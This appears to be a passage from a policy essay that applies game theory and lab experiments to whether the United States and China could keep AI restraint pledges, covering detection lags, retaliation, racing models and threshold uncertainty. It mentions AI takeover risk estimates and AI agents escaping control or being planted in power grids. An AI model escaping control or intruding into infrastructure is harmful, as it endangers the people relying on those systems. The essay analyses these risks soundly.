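The table below changes one assumption of Papenhausen's model at a time. It keeps D = 9 throughout and W = 1 in every row except the fourth. It shows the risk at which the prisoner's dilemma ends and how confident a government must be in its rival when the risk is 20%.

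| Assumption | Prisoner's dilemma ends at | Confidence needed at q = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10% | 44% |
| The government would win 80% of races | 10% | 56% |
| The government would win 20% of races | 10% | 24% |
| Winning gains, and losing costs, half as much | 5% | 22% |
| Holding back costs a government 0.5 | 15% | 72% |
| The loser's AI is as dangerous as the winner's | 10% | None |

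A government that would probably win needs more confidence that its rival will hold back than one that would probably lose, because it gives up more if it holds back alone. It may not want the pledge at all. With an 80% chance of winning, it prefers racing over mutual restraint if the risk is below about 6%, so for that government the game is deadlock. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the laggard was harder to satisfy. The results differ because the leader in their model can pause and still expect to win, while in Papenhausen's model even a strong government loses if it holds back alone.

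The private benefits of winning may also be smaller than advocates of racing think, as *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues. For example, spies might soon copy the winner's work. If that halved the difference in payoff between winning and losing, the race would stop being a prisoner's dilemma once the risk reached about 5%.

Papenhausen assumes that the first superintelligence could stop any later one, so only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe. If the loser finishes its AI too, and it is just as dangerous, a race brings two chances of catastrophe. A government that holds back removes one of them even if its rival goes ahead. Once each AI's risk of causing a catastrophe is above 1/9, or about 11%, removing that chance is worth more than the chance of winning, and the game becomes harmony. If the loser's AI were only half as likely as the winner's to cause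 a catastrophe, the threshold would be 22%. Papenhausen raised this possibility in reply to a reader, and it deserves more attention because the pledge could hold without trust or inspectors.

The model also leaves out the drawbacks of pausing. A government that held back would give up medicines, economic growth and military uses, and its companies would lobby against the pledge. One of Papenhausen's readers added that a decision-maker might see superintelligence as a way to escape ageing and death. If holding back lowers a government's payoff by 0.5, half the value of winning, the race remains a prisoner's dilemma until the risk reaches 15%.

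Abraham and colleagues also studied a version of their model in which each country picks a pace and keeps to it until AGI arrives, earning returns from lesser AI in the meantime. In the earlier stag hunt, with c = 3 and a 10% chance of AGI arriving in each round, mutual restraint breaks down if accelerating alone earns a country more than about 0.11 extra per round from lesser AI. That is small beside the 6 that each country expects from AGI under mutual restraint, but it adds up over a long race. These returns could therefore cause a pledge to fail even if both governments agreed that racing to AGI was not worth the risk.

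In most of these models, each side also chooses only once. But in *Racing to Ruin*, a model of rival firms described in *Import AI 468* (Clark, 2026), a firm can stop after seeing its rival stop.

### When the governments disagree about the risk

Suppose now that the two governments disagree about the risk. Washington puts it at 5% and Beijing at 20%, each knows the other's estimate, and W = 1 and D = 9 for both. Washington then sees a prisoner's dilemma and Beijing sees a stag hunt. As in the mismatched version of the grid pledge, both defect, so one optimistic government is enough to draw a more worried one into the race.

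Doubt about the other side's estimate of the risk can also defeat the pledge, as it could the grid pledge, but it matters less as the risk grows. Suppose American officials see one chance in four that Chinese leaders put the risk below 10%, which leaves them at most 75% confident that China will hold back. If both governments actually put the risk at 12%, they need 81% confidence, so the pledge fails. If both put it at 20%, they need only 44%, so the doubt does no harm. Evidence that superintelligence is dangerous makes restraint more attractive and reduces the trust it requires, as long as each government knows the other has seen the evidence and believes it.

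Each government may also think its own engineers are more careful than the other side's. Suppose Washington sees a 5% risk from an American superintelligence and a 40% risk from a Chinese one. If China holds back, Washington gets 0.5 by building and 0 by holding back. If China builds, Washington gets about −1.9 by racing and −4.2 by holding back, because racing gives it an even chance of preventing a Chinese victory. Washington therefore builds whatever China does. Beijing may think the same about American engineers, and the two would then be in a prisoner's dilemma even though each considered the other's project extremely dangerous.

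Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this kind of argument in 2024. He wanted the United States to build a healthy lead so that it could use part of it for safety. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) object that this assumes the American government would use its lead that way, and that China would neither attack first nor refuse American terms afterwards.

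The opposite belief would help the pledge. A country far behind might think it could win only by skipping so many safety precautions that its own AI would be more dangerous than its rival's. If it put the risk at 50% for its own AI and 10% for its rival's, its payoff would be −2.9 from joining the race and −1.8 from letting the rival win, so it would hold back whatever the rival did.

### What do the leaders believe?

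Neither Trump nor Xi appears to have given a figure for the risk, so the evidence is indirect. Rendall and colleagues cite Trump's declaration that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and his promise to keep the United States ahead of China. They find that his administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned. A president who talks this way thinks either that the risk is small or that the prize is very large, and either belief would make a prisoner's dilemma more likely. But Trump's government has not behaved as if it were in an all-out race. It has repeatedly loosened controls on exporting advanced chips to China, and Bessent has put AI agents that escape control on the agenda for talks with Beijing.

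The heads of American AI companies have been more explicit. According to Papenhausen, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both put the risk of an AI takeover at 10% or more, while Sam Altman of OpenAI has said it is "not zero". Papenhausen concludes that, on these executives' own views, cooperation with China should be possible. But that depends heavily on how bad they think a catastrophe would be. Somebody who puts the risk at exactly 10% needs complete confidence that China will cooperate if a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, but only about 9% confidence if it is 99 times as bad. In any case, the executives would not decide whether to keep a treaty.

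Roussel and colleagues think leaders increasingly see losing control as more damaging. They cite public warnings from researchers, polls in which 64% of Americans opposed building superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe, and the AI safety institutes that governments set up from 2023. Most of this evidence comes from Western scientists and American voters or dates from the Biden administration, so it is a poor guide to Trump's beliefs and an even poorer guide to Xi's.

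China does not seem to be racing to superintelligence, at least in public, according to Rendall and colleagues. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that "US-associated actors" are almost entirely responsible for the story that it is racing. In 2025, however, the chief executive of Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, announced a plan to pursue superintelligence, with more than $53 billion in investment. Xi has spoken of the risk of losing control of AI, but a government that planned to build superintelligence would also want its rival to worry about that risk.

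China's apparent restraint could mean that its leaders fear losing control, but they might equally lack the chips for a race or doubt that superintelligence is possible. If they doubt it is possible, W and D would both seem remote, and they would have no reason to race or to worry. Their restraint would last only until they changed their minds. Rendall and colleagues warn that American talk of a race could itself push China into one.

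## When does the prospect of retaliation keep a pledge?

Real governments decide every year whether to keep a pledge, and each can respond to a breach by breaking the pledge too. The prospect of that retaliation can sustain a pledge even in a prisoner's dilemma, as long as the retaliation comes soon enough and hurts enough to cancel what the cheater gained in the meantime.

Suppose the grid pledge is the prisoner's dilemma with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, and Washington and Beijing decide every year whether to search. Each follows a rule called *grim trigger*, under which a government complies until it catches the other side searching and then searches every year. A government that cheats gets 5 a year until its rival responds and 1 a year afterwards, instead of the 3 a year it could have had by complying.

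### How long can a breach stay hidden?

Whether this threat deters cheating depends partly on the *discount factor*, δ, which measures how much a government values the next period relative to the present one, on a scale from 0 to 1. If δ is 0.9, a payoff of 3 next period is worth 2.7 today, and permanent mutual compliance is worth R / (1 − δ), or 30.

It also depends on the *detection lag*, the time between a breach and the other side's response. If the lag is n periods, a cheat gets T for n periods and P from then on, which is worth

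T(1 − δⁿ) / (1 − δ) + δⁿP / (1 − δ).

Complying is at least as good when

δⁿ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

For the grid pledge, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. Since 0.9⁶ is 0.53 and 0.9⁷ is 0.48, restraint holds with a lag of up to six years. If the agents found much more, so that T was 9, the right-hand side would be 0.75 and restraint would hold with a lag of at most two years.

The discount factor must also account for the chance that there will be no next period. If a government values next year at 0.95 of this year, but sees a 10% chance that new technology will make the pledge irrelevant by then, its discount factor is about 0.86, and the longest lag the pledge can survive drops from six years to four. Politicians may be less patient than their countries. Trump must leave office in January 2029, so his successor would face any retaliation for a breach that China discovered in 2030.

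Under the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, retaliation could follow a violation with very little lag. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, called the treaty straightforwardly self-enforcing because each side could easily detect the other's atmospheric tests and resume its own. The United States and the Soviet Union had argued for years over a ban on all tests, which would have required inspections that the Soviet Union refused.

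The bad equilibrium still exists when the game is repeated, because neither government gains by complying if it expects the other to search every year whatever happens. The choice between grim trigger and constant searching is therefore a stag hunt, and the assurance threshold depends on the lag. The table gives the total discounted payoffs over all years for δ = 0.9.

| Lag | Both comply | Defects alone | Complies alone | Both defect | Confidence needed |
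|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 30 | 14.0 | 9.0 | 10 | 6% |
| 3 years | 30 | 20.8 | 7.3 | 10 | 23% |
| 6 years | 30 | 28.7 | 5.3 | 10 | 79% |
| 7 years | 30 | 30.9 | 4.8 | 10 | No level is enough |

With a detection lag of one year, a government should comply even if it thinks the other side will probably cheat, because it would lose little before it found out. With a lag of six years, the pledge still passes the test for δⁿ, but each government would have to be 79% confident that the other would comply. Faster detection makes cheating less profitable and trust less risky.

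### False alarms

Under grim trigger, one mistake ends mutual restraint permanently. Suppose that in any year when the other side complies, each government has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that the other side searched, perhaps because a third country's spies left software in the grid. Mutual restraint would then last about ten years on average, even if neither side cheated.

*Tit-for-tat* is milder. A government that follows it complies at first and then does whatever the other side did in the previous period, so a government that cheats can end the punishment by complying again. But a false alarm can start a cycle of retaliation. If Washington wrongly thinks that Beijing searched in 2027, it searches in 2028, Beijing searches in response in 2029, and Washington does the same in 2030. Each year the side that searches gets 5 and the other gets 0, so each averages 2.5 instead of the 3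 it would get if both complied. Another false alarm can then lead both to search every year, and they won't stop unless one of them overlooks a real search.

A more forgiving government might ignore one in five apparent breaches, chosen at random. If both governments did this and the false alarm rate were still 5%, each would receive an average payoff of about 2.8 a year. A rival would still lose by cheating if δ were 0.9 and the response normally came the next year. Under those conditions, the rival would gain by cheating only if the government forgave more than about 22% of apparent breaches.

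A government could instead wait for two apparent breaches in a row before responding, since two in a row would rarely happen by accident. But a rival that worked out this rule could search every second year without ever facing a response, and would average 4. The best amount of forgiveness depends on how noisy the signals are, and for AI they are likely to be noisy. LaRoche warns of one such false alarm, in which one government might mistake the other's technical failure for an attack. Asking over the new incident channel could clear up some false alarms, though a cheat would answer the same way as an innocent government.

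### When would rivals pace themselves?

In the grid example, the same choice recurs every year, but in a race to build more capable AI, each side's past choices add up, and so does the danger. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modelled such a race between two firms to find out when they would slow down without a government forcing them to.

At every moment, each firm picks a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past progress. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, which is slower than racing. There is no risk while the more capable firm stays at or below the level that safety research has reached. Above that level, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits, and it may become more likely as the leading firm gets further ahead of safety research. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and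 shrinks at a lower rate β with its rival's. Each firm can see the other's capability.

Two patterns of behaviour matter most. In *racing*, both firms always go at full speed. In *pacing*, firms that are level advance together at the speed of safety research. If one pulls ahead, the other races to catch up, and the leader slows down to let it catch up if the leader benefits from doing so. Fudenberg and Koh found that whether each pattern is an equilibrium depends on the *effective hazard*, which is the constant rate of disaster that would make racing as valuable as it is under the actual, changing rate.

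| Effective hazard | Racing | Pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Equilibrium | Level firms cannot sustain it |
| From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α | Equilibrium | Equilibrium |
| Above (1 − g)α | Not an equilibrium | Equilibrium |

The factor 1 − g is how much faster racing is than pacing, and α − β is how fast profits grow when both firms advance together. Below the lower cutoff, both firms value the extra growth from racing more than the safety they give up. They are in deadlock, and no threat can help because neither firm minds if the other races too. Between the cutoffs, both would rather pace, but each races if it expects the other to race regardless, as in a stag hunt. Above the upper cutoff, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

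In one of the paper's examples, α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard is 0.9. A firm with a small lead has just reached the limit of what is safe. If its rival will race regardless, the leader gets 0.3448 by racing and 0.3396 by slowing down until the rival catches up, so it races for a gain of only 1.5%. If the rival would slow down once it had caught up, the leader would wait for it.

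Pacing is easier to sustain when disaster is more likely, when firms are more patient and when safety research is faster. Faster safety research helps mainly because it leaves less to gain from racing. But if the risk rises in proportion to how far capabilities exceed safety, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety research moves almost as fast as firms can advance capabilities. Firms also have to start pacing before capabilities get too far ahead of safety. After that, waiting for safety to catch up means forgoing so much profit, while still facing so much risk, that both firms keep racing.

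Fudenberg and Koh also studied pacing under grim trigger, with an upper limit on the hazard. They found that firms can pace permanently exactly when each would always prefer pacing to a race. This agrees with the lag condition for the grid pledge, which reduces to R ≥ P when n = 0, because δⁿ is then 1.

### Hidden progress

AI companies use new models internally before they release them, so Fudenberg and Koh added a fixed lag L, during which a new model earns nothing, poses no risk and cannot be seen by the rival. A firm that secretly races while its rival paces builds up a lead of (1 − g)L before the rival can respond, and then keeps it. Below the lower cutoff, firms cannot sustain pacing, whatever the lag. Above the upper cutoff, they can sustain it at every lag, provided that each expects the other to pace. Between the two, if the hazard always stays below the upper cutoff, they can sustain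 it only up to a maximum lag. Racing is also an equilibrium at every lag.

The longest lag that pacing can survive is very sensitive to the danger. In the same example, with a discount rate of 3 but a constant hazard whenever capability is above the safe level, that lag is 0.09 of the model's units of time at a hazard of 0.6. It is about seven times as long, 0.61, at a hazard of 0.9, and there is no limit from 1 upwards. Two rivals who are only slightly better off pacing than racing would therefore need to see almost everything the other does, but they could manage with much less if they shared a grave danger.

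Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for example by letting in outside evaluators such as METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Verification would be a similar arrangement between the United States and China.

In a footnote, Fudenberg and Koh say that their results "might also apply to US-China AI competition." They note that pacing would be easier if the firms in their model, which care only about profits, also counted the harm to society, as a government presumably would. But a firm that falls behind in the model still earns profits and can always race to catch up, while a government might expect to lose much more by falling behind.

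### Faster news can make things worse

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study how quickly each side must learn that the other has stopped. In their model, a firm that stops cannot start again, and the danger ends once both have stopped. If each firm can immediately see that the other has stopped, the race ends at or before a definite level of capability. If firms find out too slowly, racing until disaster strikes can be an equilibrium, because a firm that stopped first would fall behind for a long time before its rival followed. In one example, this happens if the average lag exceeds 15 units of time. The threshold is that high only because racing is so dangerous in the example that a disaster is likely within about one unit.

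Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect that its rival would never stop. Suppose each firm sees only an 8% chance that the other is willing to stop. In the same example, if the average lag is longer than about 2.3 units, two willing firms can agree to stop at the same moment, and both will keep the agreement. If the lag is between about 0.6 and 2.3 units, no such agreement holds, and every equilibrium ends in disaster. Below about 0.6 units, restraint becomes possible again.

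The middle range is so bad because quicker news means a firm loses less by waiting. Each firm would rather continue until it has proof that its rival has stopped, and if both wait for proof, neither stops. Stopping first and relying on the other to follow is the better choice only when news is very fast. Somewhat better intelligence about Chinese data centres might therefore not help a pledge to stop, if trust was as low as in this example. The paper also mentions US–China competition as a possible application, again in a footnote.

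### A long future makes for hard bargaining

Patience can help governments keep an agreement, but it can also stop them from reaching one. Fearon modelled two states that must first settle on one of two deals and then keep it in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each prefers a different deal, but both prefer either deal to none. Each holds out at first, hoping the other will give in, and both go without the benefits of an agreement in the meantime.

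States hold out longer for the deal they prefer when the deal will last longer and when they care more about the future, because the preferred deal is then worth more and a year's delay matters less. In Fearon's example, each side's preferred deal is about 20% better for it than the other deal. If the states discount the future by 10% a year and neither gives in at once, they take one year on average to agree and have a 63% chance of agreeing within a year. By the same formula, a discount rate of 5% would double the average delay to two years and cut the chance of agreeing within a year to 39%.

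A limit on training large AI models could easily lead to this kind of standoff. The United States might want each country to stay at its present level, to preserve the American lead, while China might want the same ceiling for both so that it could catch up. Fearon interprets the early nuclear arms race in a similar way. In June 1955 the US secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that this gave the United States bargaining power it should not give up for little in return. An American official who thinks that chip shortages are slowing China down has the same reason to wait.

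Fearon also found that lopsided deals are harder to enforce. Suppose compliance with the grid pledge is worth 3.5 a year to Washington and 2.5 to Beijing, instead of 3 to each. With δ = 0.9, Washington would keep the pledge at a lag of up to nine years, but Beijing would keep it only at a lag of up to four. A hard bargainer may therefore win terms that the other side will not keep.

Fearon predicts that governments that expect no deal to be enforceable will discuss monitoring, settle for vague promises or not negotiate at all. The vague results of the September 2026 summit fit this prediction, though any dialogue might produce something similar in its first weeks. His evidence on bargaining is only suggestive. The model allows only two deals, whereas real negotiators can often compromise between two positions, and he acknowledges that leaders' patience is hard to measure.

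### What if the first breach is decisive?

All these threats work only if the victim of a breach can still respond. Leopold Aschenbrenner argues in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, that a rival's lead in superintelligence would remove that ability. He compares a lead of one to three years to the technological advantage of the American-led coalition that defeated the Iraqi army in the 100-hour ground campaign of the 1991 Gulf War. If AI began to improve itself very quickly, he argues, a lead of months might be decisive. He thinks the leader could even find and disable its rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could use them.

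The lag condition shows how much this matters. Let q be the probability that a cheat gains a decisive lead before its rival responds, and suppose that it then gets T for good. Complying is at least as good when

δⁿ(1 − q) ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

For the grid payoffs and δ = 0.9, the highest q at which restraint survives falls from 44% with a lag of one year to 6% with a lag of six years. If q is above 50%, no threat of retaliation is enough, even if both governments are perfectly patient and the response is immediate. The lag and q are also likely to rise together, since a longer secret head start makes a decisive lead more likely.

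Aschenbrenner contrasts AI with the arms control of the 1980s. The United States and the Soviet Union each kept thousands of nuclear weapons, so neither could gain much by secretly building more. A world with no nuclear weapons would be less stable, because the first country to build a few could threaten everyone else. He likens AI to this second case and calls "breakout" too easy. Fearon noticed a similar problem in civil wars, where a faction that seizes power with a single breach can leave its opponents too weak to punish it.

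One reply is that the rival can act before the lead is decisive. Katzke and Futerman argue that a country can race for such a lead without a serious risk of war only if its rivals do not understand what is at stake, cannot see the project or think they can win the race themselves. Anyone who believes the lead would be decisive must expect rivals to understand this too, and a project on that scale would be hard to hide. If Katzke and Futerman are right, q is small, because the response would come while the project was still under way. Aschenbrenner partly agrees, since he expects countries that are behind to have a strong incentive to disable the leader's data centres before it is too late. But this reply relies on the threat of war, rather than the agreement, to restrain the leader. It also assumes that a rival can tell from outside how close a project is to success.

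Others doubt that any lead would be so decisive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a "decisive strategic advantage" as one sufficient for complete world domination. According to the forum post *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, advocates of racing seldom use the term, and Dario Amodei has written instead of "robust military superiority". This difference matters because a militarily inferior country can still retaliate, especially if some of its nuclear missiles would survive an attack. In Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), experts debated whether AGI would fundamentally change the nuclear balance or mainly give more actors destructive power.

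The objection also counts against Aschenbrenner's own plan, in which the United States, once sure of its lead, would offer China a guarantee of non-interference in return for safety rules. If the lead were decisive, China could not punish the United States for breaking that guarantee. Chinese leaders who foresaw this would have more reason to race now.

Aschenbrenner's argument is strongest against a pledge not to build superintelligence, if the last steps could be fast and secret. It is much weaker against pledges about incident reports or grid searches, because a single breach would leave the other side fully able to respond.

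### What would retaliation consist of?

A government can respond to a search of its grid by searching the other side's, but retaliating in kind may be unattractive when other AI pledges are broken. If one side secretly raced, the other could race too, but doing so would put itself in greater danger. A government would also gain little by concealing its own next accident because the other side had concealed one. Governments could instead retaliate in other areas, with tariffs, export bans or, at the extreme, sabotage.

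The two countries have recent practice in economic retaliation. They raised tariffs in turn until some exceeded 100%, according to *US, China open high-level talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026), and then agreed on a truce in Busan, South Korea, which capped American tariffs on Chinese goods at about 20%. Tariffs are public, so each side could respond to the other almost at once. China can also restrict its exports of rare earths, metals that American manufacturers need for cars and advanced chips. In September 2026 the two governments extended the truce to 10 January 2027, according to The Korea Times' *Details on US, China trade talks to come on Monday, says Greer* (2026). The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said they had also agreed to leave some matters aside in any future trade dispute. That would protect the trade in question but leave each side with fewer ways to punish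 the other.

The most obvious American punishment for breaching an AI pledge would be to cut off advanced chips. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Greer kept export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment out of the September talks, although Beijing had consistently wanted to reopen the issue. *Details on US, China trade talks to come on Sept 28* (The Straits Times, 2026) says the reason was to protect America's technological advantage. Washington can still tighten the controls at any time. But a threat deters only if the other side knows which conduct would trigger it, and the two governments have not connected chips to any AI pledge.

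Such a link would make some difference. Suppose the loss of chips and other trade lowered the payoff for mutual defection in the grid example from 1 to 0. With δ = 0.9 and T = 5, restraint would survive a lag of up to eight years instead of six. With T = 9, it would survive up to three years instead of two.

The United States could still retaliate by withholding chips from China. PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) reports that by 11 May 2026 the US Commerce Department had approved the sale of 879,868 fairly advanced Nvidia and AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million that the two manufacturers had asked to sell. Not all of those approvals led to sales, and in November Nvidia said that it had stopped shipping the chips to China.

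A link would also have drawbacks. Washington can threaten to cut off only what it would otherwise sell, so it would have to let China buy chips for as long as China complied. Those chips would help China build more capable AI, and might make cheating on a limit more rewarding. A link could spread trouble from one area to another. If chips depended on an AI pledge, a false alarm about a grid could start a trade war, and a quarrel over tariffs could end the pledge.

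Beijing now has little reason to think that good conduct on AI would protect its chip supply. In mid-November 2026 the Trump administration blocked Chinese companies' remote access to the latest chips, after a controversy over Megaspeed, a Singapore company whose chips they had been using. A few days later, PBS News quoted Bessent as saying that "the proper chip restrictions are in place". He did not make them conditional on China keeping its promises about AI.

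## Do people keep such agreements in experiments and simulations?

In laboratory games, most people keep up mutual restraint when the payoffs favour it by a wide margin, but most defect when restraint is a risky equilibrium. People are also much better at avoiding a shared disaster when they know exactly where the danger begins, and nobody knows where it begins with AI.

### Students in a repeated dilemma

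Experimenters cannot have students play a prisoner's dilemma forever, so after each round a computer randomly determines whether the pair will play another. A 90% chance of another round works like a discount factor of 0.9. When a game ends, each student starts a new one with a new partner.

*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled data from 15 papers, in which 2,415 people made 157,170 choices. Its main measure is whether players complied in the first round. By their seventh game, 14% complied when the discount factor was too low for any threat of retaliation to work, and 49% complied when it was high enough. So even when mutual restraint was an equilibrium, about half of the players defected.

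The assurance threshold, which Dal Bó and Fréchette calculated for a choice between grim trigger and constant defection, explains much of the remaining variation in compliance. In games where it was 50% or less, 56% of players complied, compared with 16% in the other games. At one extreme, the threshold in one game works out at about 5%, and 86% of players complied. At the other, in a game where complying alone greatly reduced a player's payoff, it works out at 80%, and hardly anyone complied.

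With a discount factor of 0.9 and a detection lag of one year, the grid pledge has a threshold of only 6%. Dal Bó and Fréchette's estimates imply that about 58% of students would comply at the start of their first game with those payoffs, and about 75% by their fifteenth. If partners choose independently, both would comply at the start of about a third of first games. Washington and Beijing would have no practice games. They have a long history with each other, but experience can lead to distrust as well as trust. Students whose last partner had started by complying were 12 percentage points more likely to comply with the next one.

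Cooperation also tends to collapse near the end of a game if players know when it will end. Leaders who expected superintelligence to settle the contest within a few years might see such an end coming.

Students in these games seem to comply more out of calculation than kindness. Dal Bó and Fréchette found no robust link between cooperation and altruism, risk aversion or gender in games where restraint was an equilibrium. That makes the results more relevant to governments, which presumably calculate too. But the students knew the payoffs and the odds of another round, and they risked only a few dollars. A government that complied alone might fear losing a war, so it would need to be far more confident than a student that the other side would comply. The effects probably run in the same direction for governments, but the percentages from these games don't carry over to them.

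The results also count against Stein's optimism about stag hunts, because students who could see each other's payoffs often failed to reach the better equilibrium. Dal Bó and Fréchette add that the same happens in ordinary coordination games.

### Accidents and false alarms

In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber studied what happens when restraint fails by accident. They recruited 384 people at Harvard to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a 7/8 chance of another round. In most sessions, a computer reversed one move in eight. The partner saw the move but not whether the player had intended it. Similarly, Beijing might find an American AI agent in its power grid and not know whether anyone had sent it there.

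People complied 49% to 61% of the time when restraint was an equilibrium, compared with 32% when it was not. In the game with the largest gains from cooperation, occasional errors did not visibly reduce compliance, but frequent errors did. People complied 78% of the time without errors, 82% when the computer reversed one move in sixteen, and 59% when it reversed one in eight.

The players adapted by becoming more patient. After a partner's first defection, they complied in the next round 63% to 77% of the time, compared with 13% to 42% in similar games without errors. Many waited for two or three defections before retaliating, as did the strategies that earned the most. The players could safely excuse a larger share of first offences than the 22% that a government could forgive at random in the grid example, because they stopped excusing offences that continued. FORRT's *Slow to Anger and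 Fast to Forgive*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the experiment, a successful one by Camerer and colleagues in 2016.

In a false alarm, unlike an accident, the accused side has done nothing and may not know that its rival suspects it. Dal Bó and Fréchette describe two experiments in which players received private and sometimes mistaken reports of each other's moves. In the first, by Aoyagi and colleagues, 10% of reports were wrong, but this made little difference to first-round compliance in the last four games. With private reports, 61% of players complied, compared with 73% when both partners saw all the reports and 65% when there were no mistakes. In the second, by Matsushima and Toyama, 78% complied in the first round when reports were right nine times in ten, but only 44% did when they were right six times in ten. Dal Bó and Fréchette would expect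 about 44% to comply if each pair met only once.

A pledge can therefore probably hold when intelligence is imperfect, but not when it is little better than chance. An American agency trying to tell from electricity use whether a Chinese data centre is training a forbidden model might be closer to the second case.

### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Two rivals who fear the same catastrophe may be in a coordination game, as Barrett argued about climate treaties, but only if they know roughly what would trigger it. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this with 500 students in Magdeburg, Germany, in groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to ten poker chips that cost €0.10 each and up to ten that cost €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group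 contributed fewer chips than a threshold, each member lost €15.

The threshold was 150 chips on average. Some groups knew it was exactly 150, while others knew only a range in which every value was equally likely. Before giving anything, each student announced a non-binding pledge.

| Possible thresholds | Expected loss from withholding one chip | Groups that ruled out disaster | Students who gave at least what they pledged |
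|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.00 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The second column shows why the game changes. An expensive chip costs a student €1 and returns €0.05, for a net cost of €0.95. Suppose the group will be just safe if every student contributes their share. If the threshold is exactly 150, a student who withholds one chip saves €0.95 but loses €15. If the threshold could be anywhere from 140 to 160, withholding one chip raises the chance of disaster by only one in twenty, for an expected loss of €0.75. That is less than the €0.95 saved, so all ten students have a reason to withhold, and they are back in a prisoner's dilemma. Withholding becomes profitable once the range is wider than 15 / 0.95, or about 15.8 chips, and behaviour differed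 sharply on either side of that point. The students' pledges were non-binding in every version, but nearly all of the students kept them in the first version and fewer than one in five did in the last.

Uncertainty about the size of the loss does not seem to have this effect, according to earlier work that Barrett and Dannenberg cite. Leaders could therefore disagree about how bad an AI catastrophe would be and still restrain themselves, as long as they all thought it bad enough and knew which capability would cause it. But researchers cannot say which capability that is.

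Suppose that the United States and China have both stopped at the most capable AI they know to be safe. One of the next 40 steps in capability will cause a disaster, and each is equally likely to be the one. A government gains 1 from taking another step, mostly through its rival's loss, and would lose 20 in a disaster. The first step carries a 1 in 40 risk, for an expected loss of 0.5, so each government takes it. Each safe step makes the next one riskier, and once 20 steps are left, another is no longer worth the risk. By then, there is a 50% chance that they have already caused the disaster.

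If testing had shown at the start that the danger lay within the next ten steps, the first step would have had an expected loss of 2, and both governments would have stayed where they were. Restraint would also hold if the loss were 1,000 instead of 20, even if the danger could begin anywhere in the next 1,000 steps. The students' cooperation collapsed over such a narrow range partly because they had only €15 to lose. Uncertainty about the threshold is therefore a serious problem for leaders who see an AI catastrophe as a very bad accident, but less of one for those who see it as the end of their country.

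The number of players also matters, because with only two, neither can assume that its own restraint makes little difference. Each student in Magdeburg was one of ten, while the United States and China are probably the only two countries that could soon reach a dangerous capability. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* makes a similar point about their emissions. If avoiding a known threshold requires cuts by both countries, each has reason to make them once it is confident that enough others will.

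#### Would a warning help?

Once the race is under way, better tests might reveal where the danger begins. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, studied a comparable situation with 240 people in groups of six. Each player started with 40 Australian dollars and could contribute up to $4 in each of ten rounds. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, its members lost 90% of their remaining money.

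When groups knew that the threshold was $120, 90% of them reached it. When they knew only that it lay between $0 and $240, 30% reached $120. Two other sets of groups started with the same wide range, then got a surprise warning halfway through that narrowed it. Narrowing the range to between $84 and $156 made little difference, with 40% of groups reaching $120. When the warning narrowed it to between $108 and $132, 70% did. With only ten groups in each version, the increase from 30% to 70% was not statistically significant, but total contributions in the second half of the game did rise significantly.

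Even after the narrow warning, only 20% of groups gave the $132 ($22 per player) that would have made them completely safe. But groups that never received a warning still gave $101 on average despite the uncertainty, when self-interested players should have given about $11. People in these games restrain themselves more than the theory predicts, but often not enough to be safe.

Bessent's plan to share methods for testing advanced models could help in the same way, if the tests showed fairly precisely which capabilities are dangerous and both governments believed the results. At present nobody can even give reliable odds. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* reports that in some studies, groups that did not know the odds did worse than groups that did, while other studies found no significant difference.

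An unequal start is another obstacle. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an experiment by Tavoni and colleagues in which a computer made three poor players give the maximum for three rounds while three rich players gave nothing. When the players took over, the rich went on giving much less. If the players could announce non-binding pledges, the rich promised to make up the difference, the poor believed them, and the groups avoided disaster much more often. The threshold was certain, so a broken promise could bring disaster on the player who broke it.

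### Simulated races

Role-playing exercises lack the clearly defined payoffs of these experiments, but they allow spying, sabotage and war. In Intelligence Rising, players play governments, such as those of the United States and China, and AI companies racing to build AI that would transform the world. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) collects the impressions of the game's three senior facilitators from 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024.

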